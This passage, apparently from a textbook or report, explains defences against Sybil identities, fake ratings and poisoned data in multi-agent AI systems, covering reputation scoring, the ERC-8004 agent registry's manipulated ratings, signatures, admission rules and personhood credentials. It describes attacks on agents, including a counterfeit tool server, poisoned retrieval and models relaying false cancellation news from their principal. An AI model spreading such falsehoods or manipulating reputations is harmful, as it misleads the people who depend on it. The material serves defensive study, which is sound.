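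*Toward Web 4.0* concludes that proofs of uniqueness based on social graphs do not transfer to agents at all, because agents are so easy to duplicate. That seems too strong if the graph links the agents' principals. The clinics and their suppliers have contracts, shared staff and years of dealings with each other, and a copied agent has none of these. But such links don't help in an open marketplace where the agents' principals are unknown.

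Known principals can also have attack edges, without deceiving anyone about who they are. The manufacturer of refrigerator C is a real company. If a dozen clinics trust it, it has a dozen attack edges, and at SybilLimit's rate for a network of a million, it could get about 120 false advisers accepted. That many would hardly matter among a million honest participants, but the clinics have only nine honest advisers. In a group that small, the clinics would do better to allow each company one adviser and check who owns the companies.

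## Reputation, provenance and admission rules

Once the clinics know which company is behind each adviser, they can take its past behaviour into account. A reputation system lets participants share their experiences, so they can judge strangers in the same way. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, shows how much this helps in a simple model where participants meet in random pairs and can gain by cheating each other. If everyone can look up who has cheated before, honesty is the better strategy for anyone who values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If participants remember only their own dealings and have 99 possible partners, they must value the next round about 99.5% as much as the present one for honesty to be the better strategy, because a cheat seldom meets the same victim again soon.

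A cheat can escape a bad record by taking a new name. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) calls this whitewashing. The cheat uses identities one after another, rather than many at once as in a Sybil attack, so a limit of one account at a time doesn't prevent whitewashing.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much whitewashing harms everyone else. In their model, participants again meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing, while a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 and the victim loses 1. In each round, a share α of the participants leaves and the same number of newcomers joins, so people stay for 1/α rounds on average. Participants can look up what each name has done, but they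 can't tell whether a new name belongs to a new person.

If names are permanent, participants can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, so nobody gains by cheating. If new names are free, a cheater can get a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation.

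A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay their dues. Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate all the same, so starting again under a new name costs more than it brings. The average payoff per round then falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

If people stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the average payoff is about 0.95. If people stay for only five rounds, the average payoff is about 0.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when α is below 0.3, the group is large and mistakes are rare. As long as names are free, a community can't avoid this loss by being more welcoming to newcomers.

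The loss falls mainly on newcomers, although they recover some of it once they become veterans. Friedman and Resnick suggest that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. They also report that when strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the one without a record had to send a card first. Purchasing assistants would treat an honest company with a new refrigerator the same way. The loss might be larger among agents than among people, because agents can come and go within hours and high turnover means a high α.

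A registration fee can replace the dues, but no single fee works well if some participants are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a participant can earn about 10 over a lifetime, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. By those figures, the fee would have to be about 100 to make cheating unprofitable for the rich, and a much lower fee would already keep the poor away.

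The model also assumes that the public record is accurate. In most real systems the record consists of ratings, and an attacker can add those too.

### Why a score that is the same for everyone fails

Suppose four participants state how much they trust each other. The clinic gives the hospital a trust of 4 and the manufacturer of refrigerator C a trust of 2. The hospital gives a repair shop 1, and the manufacturer gives it 2. In total, the hospital receives 4, the repair shop 3 and the manufacturer 2.

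This scoring method is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are. Now the manufacturer registers a false clinic, a false hospital and a false repair shop, and copies all the links. The pattern then has two identical halves that meet at the manufacturer. Swapping the halves leaves the pattern unchanged, so every symmetric method must give the false hospital the same score as the real one. The manufacturer, which used to rank below the real hospital, has gained an identity that ties with it, without any honest participant having to trust a false one.

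Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, used an argument of this kind to prove that no symmetric method can protect its ranking against Sybil identities unless it gives everyone the same score. According to Loiseau, this is true even if the attacker can add only one identity. The result covers plain averages of ratings and PageRank, the method Google introduced to rank web pages.

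### Scores that start from someone you trust

The clinic can do better by computing scores from its own position, since it knows that it is real. One such method, max-flow, treats each statement of trust as a pipe as wide as the trust stated, and calculates how much could flow from the clinic to each participant. The hospital gets 4, the manufacturer 2 and the repair shop 3, as before. But any flow to the manufacturer's false identities must pass through the clinic's pipe to the manufacturer, so none of them can score above 2.

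Max-flow stops the manufacturer from raising its own score by creating extra identities, but the manufacturer can still improve its rank by lowering the repair shop's score. It could split into two identities, one that receives the clinic's trust and one that vouches for the repair shop. The repair shop's score would then drop from 3 to 1, below the manufacturer's unchanged score of 2.

The attacker may also have any number of false identities with a score of 2. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, compare the total reputation of an attacker's identities with the reputation the attacker would have if those identities counted as one. Under max-flow, the ratio of the first to the second can grow without limit. This is a serious problem if every adviser above some score gets a vote, but hardly matters if the clinic picks only the single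 best adviser.

PathRank protects both scores and ranking. It finds the shortest path of trust from the clinic to each participant. If the length of a link is 1 divided by the trust, the hospital is at a distance of 0.25, the manufacturer at 0.5 and the repair shop at 1. The manufacturer can't increase the distance of anyone closer to the clinic than itself, because their shortest paths don't go through it, and all its false identities are farther away than it is. But the method ignores most of the evidence, so a supplier that twenty clinics recommend may rank no higher than one with a single good recommendation.

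A trusted starting point does not by itself prevent manipulation. Stannat and colleagues mention a version of PageRank that follows links at random from a chosen participant, which an attacker can exploit with one extra identity. Christiano writes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016) that operators have protected many systems in practice only by keeping the algorithm secret, avoiding high stakes or using other information to spot malicious users. A public register of agents that handle money can hardly keep its rules secret or its stakes low. Christiano proposes a system with a proved guarantee instead.

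### The ratings in a public register of agents

The first registers of AI agents under the ERC-8004 standard opened on Ethereum in January 2026. One register gives each agent an identity, and another collects ratings from the agents' clients. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the records of three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and flagged most of the reviewers as likely Sybil identities.

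| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose score they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

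Manipulation affected scores least on Ethereum, where it also cost the most, though even 5.5 cents is trivial for a seller of refrigerators. Price alone doesn't explain the differences, because Ethereum also had a higher share of flagged reviewers than BNB Smart Chain.

*AgentValve* (2026) reports that over 98% of the ratings include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, which leaves little that anyone could check. On each blockchain, one top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. The standard forbids an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but it identifies them by their account addresses, so the manufacturer could get around the rule by using another account.

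The standard already has an optional proof-of-payment field. Making it compulsory would rule out ratings from accounts that never bought anything. But the manufacturer could still buy from itself. It would get its money back, so each false rating would cost little more than the transaction fee.

The clinics could still use the register, because anyone can read the individual ratings. They could ignore the overall score and start from the accounts of clinics they know, as the result on symmetric scores suggests. For most agents, they would probably find no rating from anyone they trust, but that would at least not mislead them.

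### What a signature proves

Ratings describe a supplier's past, while provenance is a verifiable record of who supplied a particular item and how it reached the system. It usually relies on digital signatures. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It computes a signature from the item and the private key, and anyone can then check whether

verify(public key, item, signature) = 1

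The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the item since. The table shows what the purchasing assistant can learn from this check on a signed data sheet for refrigerator C.

| Question | Does the signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the data sheet since? | Yes |
| Did somebody with this private key sign it? | Yes |
| Does the key belong to the manufacturer? | Only if someone the clinic trusts has confirmed this |
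| Did the manufacturer's own staff sign it? | No, since a thief may have the key |
| Is the temperature range correct? | No |
| Is this supplier independent of the others? | No |

Signatures defend well against modification and impersonation, but an injection-only attacker can sign its own additions. For example, a false data sheet signed by the real manufacturer would pass every signature check.

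They still help a system to learn from experience, because it can connect a false text with its supplier. One of the document filters that Kumar and Sahaym built works this way. It estimates the probability that a text is harmful and blocks the text if the estimate exceeds

1/(1 + ρκ)

where ρ is the harm of admitting a poisoned text relative to that of blocking an honest one, and κ depends on the source's record. With ρ at 4 and a neutral κ of 1, the filter blocks texts at an estimate above 20%. For a well-behaved source with a κ of 0.25 the threshold rises to 50%, and for a suspect one with a κ of 4 it falls to about 6%. (These values are invented.) Kumar and Sahaym claim no detection result for this mechanism. They note that its resistance to Sybil identities comes entirely from whoever checks the identities, and they exclude fluent falsehoods with legitimate provenance from the problem.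 An attacker may also try to turn such a filter against honest sources by lowering their standing.

A signed tool registry has the same strengths and limits. An agent that knows the official supplier's key can reject a copy under the same name. That would not have helped with the counterfeit Postmark server, because npm had no official one to compare it with, and the counterfeit's developer could have validly signed the harmful version as well as the harmless ones. But a signature on each version would have made it easy to find everything else from the same developer.

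An agent can be the genuine sender of a message and still have no authority over its subject. In the meeting experiments by Chugh and colleagues, a signature would have shown which agent sent the false news of a cancellation, but not whether that agent was entitled to cancel anything. The models refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on false information when the principal gave it to them as fact. The researchers propose layers between agents, with identity at the bottom, rules on who may send what in the middle, and investigation and penalties at the top. The upper layers depend on identity, which does little on its own.

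Provenance also gets lost when an agent saves a supplier's claim to shared memory in its own words, because the note then carries the agent's signature instead of the supplier's. To prevent this, each note has to list the items it came from, and later readers have to trust it no more than the least reliable of those items.

### Who may add, and how much

The simplest admission rule is an allowlist, which lets only named suppliers add anything. It works well for a hospital's internal store. On an open market, it blocks unknown suppliers but doesn't prevent an approved one from exaggerating, and the assistant gets no information about refrigerators from unlisted companies.

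Review before publication lets strangers contribute, but someone has to look at each contribution first, which takes a lot of work. At the official MCP catalogue's rate of about 195 new servers a day, one hour per server would occupy 24 full-time reviewers, not counting updates. Reviewers also need something they can check. They may recognise harmful code, but they can't tell from a data sheet whether a door seal will last.

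Rate limits don't require judgement about content, but they have to count the right thing. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions registered 15,607 agents, nearly half of the total, with up to 182 agents in one transaction. A limit on transactions would have missed most of these registrations. A limit per account could block hundreds of unrelated people who use the same platform. The top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* attributes part of this concentration to platforms that register agents for their users.

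It is normal for one person or organization to have many agents. A clinic with a few permanent agents may start ten more for an hour to compare prices. Limiting it to one agent would be like limiting it to one employee. The limit should apply to the combined influence of its agents, so the clinic could run as many as it likes, but they would share one vote, one quota of additions and one reputation.

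The same applies to retrieval. Suppose the assistant reads k texts and accepts at most c of them from each source. An attacker with g sources can then supply up to

min(g · c, k)/k

of what it reads. With k at 5 and c at 1, a manufacturer with five supplier accounts can fill the whole list. If the rule counts principals instead of accounts, it gets one place in five. This is also how admission can supply the number that the proofs about votes and retrieved texts take for granted. With ten texts from ten different principals, of which only one is dishonest, at most one text is malicious, and a guarantee against one malicious text applies.

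Reputation, provenance and admission rules need credentials that connect an agent to an accountable principal. At a minimum, a credential would have to identify the principal, state what the agent may do on the principal's behalf, and expire or be revocable. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

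The Model Context Protocol's authentication rules solve the narrower problem of whether a client may use a server. They are optional, and local servers normally get their credentials in other ways. According to the changelog for the protocol's June 2025 revision, clients that use the rules have to name the server they want an access token for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another. That limits what a fake server can do with a user's other accounts, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing one, and a fake ordering tool could comply with every rule.

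How much of this a single organisation can arrange depends on where its agents work. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they set out who can act in each type of system. An organisation that runs all the agents can impose any rule it likes, while the clinics would have to agree on rules for their shared store. In an open environment, an organisation can restrict what its own agents do, rely on rules and infrastructure that others provide, or decide not to deploy the agent at all.

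### One credential per person

A credential that names its holder makes that person accountable but also exposes them. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that anonymous accounts cause trouble mostly because people can throw them away, not because they are anonymous. Someone who gets banned opens another account. *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015) makes a similar case in response to a dispute over Facebook's real-name policy.

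A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are, and nobody can have two. Friedman and Resnick described an early version in 2001 called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one for each community. People may still use ordinary names, but others will distrust anyone who does. In their model, this system restores nearly full cooperation without dues or fees.

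The intermediary does not need to learn which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, a blind signature, with an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet, puts it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the closed envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, so the applicant has a signed name that the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary can still guess whose name it is if it appears in the community minutes later, so the applicant should wait a random time before using it.

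Someone still has to check that each applicant is a different person. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person to get their credential. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which is a physical version of testing all identities at once.

Personhood credentials suit communities of people better than markets of companies, because they show that each adviser has a different real person behind it, but not that those people form their opinions independently. If six employees of the manufacturer lent it their credentials, it could register six advisers, enough to overturn the clinics' vote of 7 to 2.

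### The case against strict admission

Some of the most valuable contributions come from people who don't want to give their names. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers, political dissidents and people in support groups for illnesses such as AIDS. In the clinics' case, the contributor might be a hospital engineer who knows that refrigerator C froze its vaccines but whose employer has a contract with the manufacturer. Blind signatures help, but they offer little protection if only three people could have known about the fault.

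Strict admission rules also favour existing suppliers. A €2,000 review is a minor expense for a large manufacturer but may be prohibitive for a workshop with two employees. If the clinics accept only suppliers with a record, a new supplier has no way to get one. The clinics may then pay more for refrigerators without ever finding out, whereas they would eventually notice an attack.

Whoever runs the allowlist, issues the credentials or chooses the trusted starting points also gains power over the market. A marketplace that sells its own tools could delay the approval of competing ones, and a supplier that loses its only credential through a mistake has no other issuer to turn to. One reason for building ERC-8004 on blockchains was to avoid such an intermediary, but its ratings show the risk of not checking who is behind an account. Several independent issuers would give suppliers an alternative,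 but an attacker could then collect a credential from each of them unless the issuers compare their lists, which is bad for privacy.

Credentials can also pass to someone who didn't earn them. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, and a buyer would also get the ratings attached to the identity. Friedman and Resnick cite a model in which sellers of high ability pass their names on to less able ones, which makes reputations less informative but not worthless. A ban on transfers would be hard to enforce, because an owner can rent out an agent without transferring its identity. Stolen keys are worse, because the victim gets blamed for what the thief does. Strict admission makes theft more attractive, because scarce credentials are more valuable.

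These drawbacks are easier to justify where an addition can do more harm. ERC-8004's designers intended something like this, with ratings for minor tasks and stronger checks where more money is at stake. *AgentValve* points out that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer can lose by relying on it. The clinics could let anyone report a fault anonymously and have a person read the reports. They could require a credential to vote on which refrigerator to buy, and allow payments only to suppliers whose identity they have checked, up to a fixed amount.
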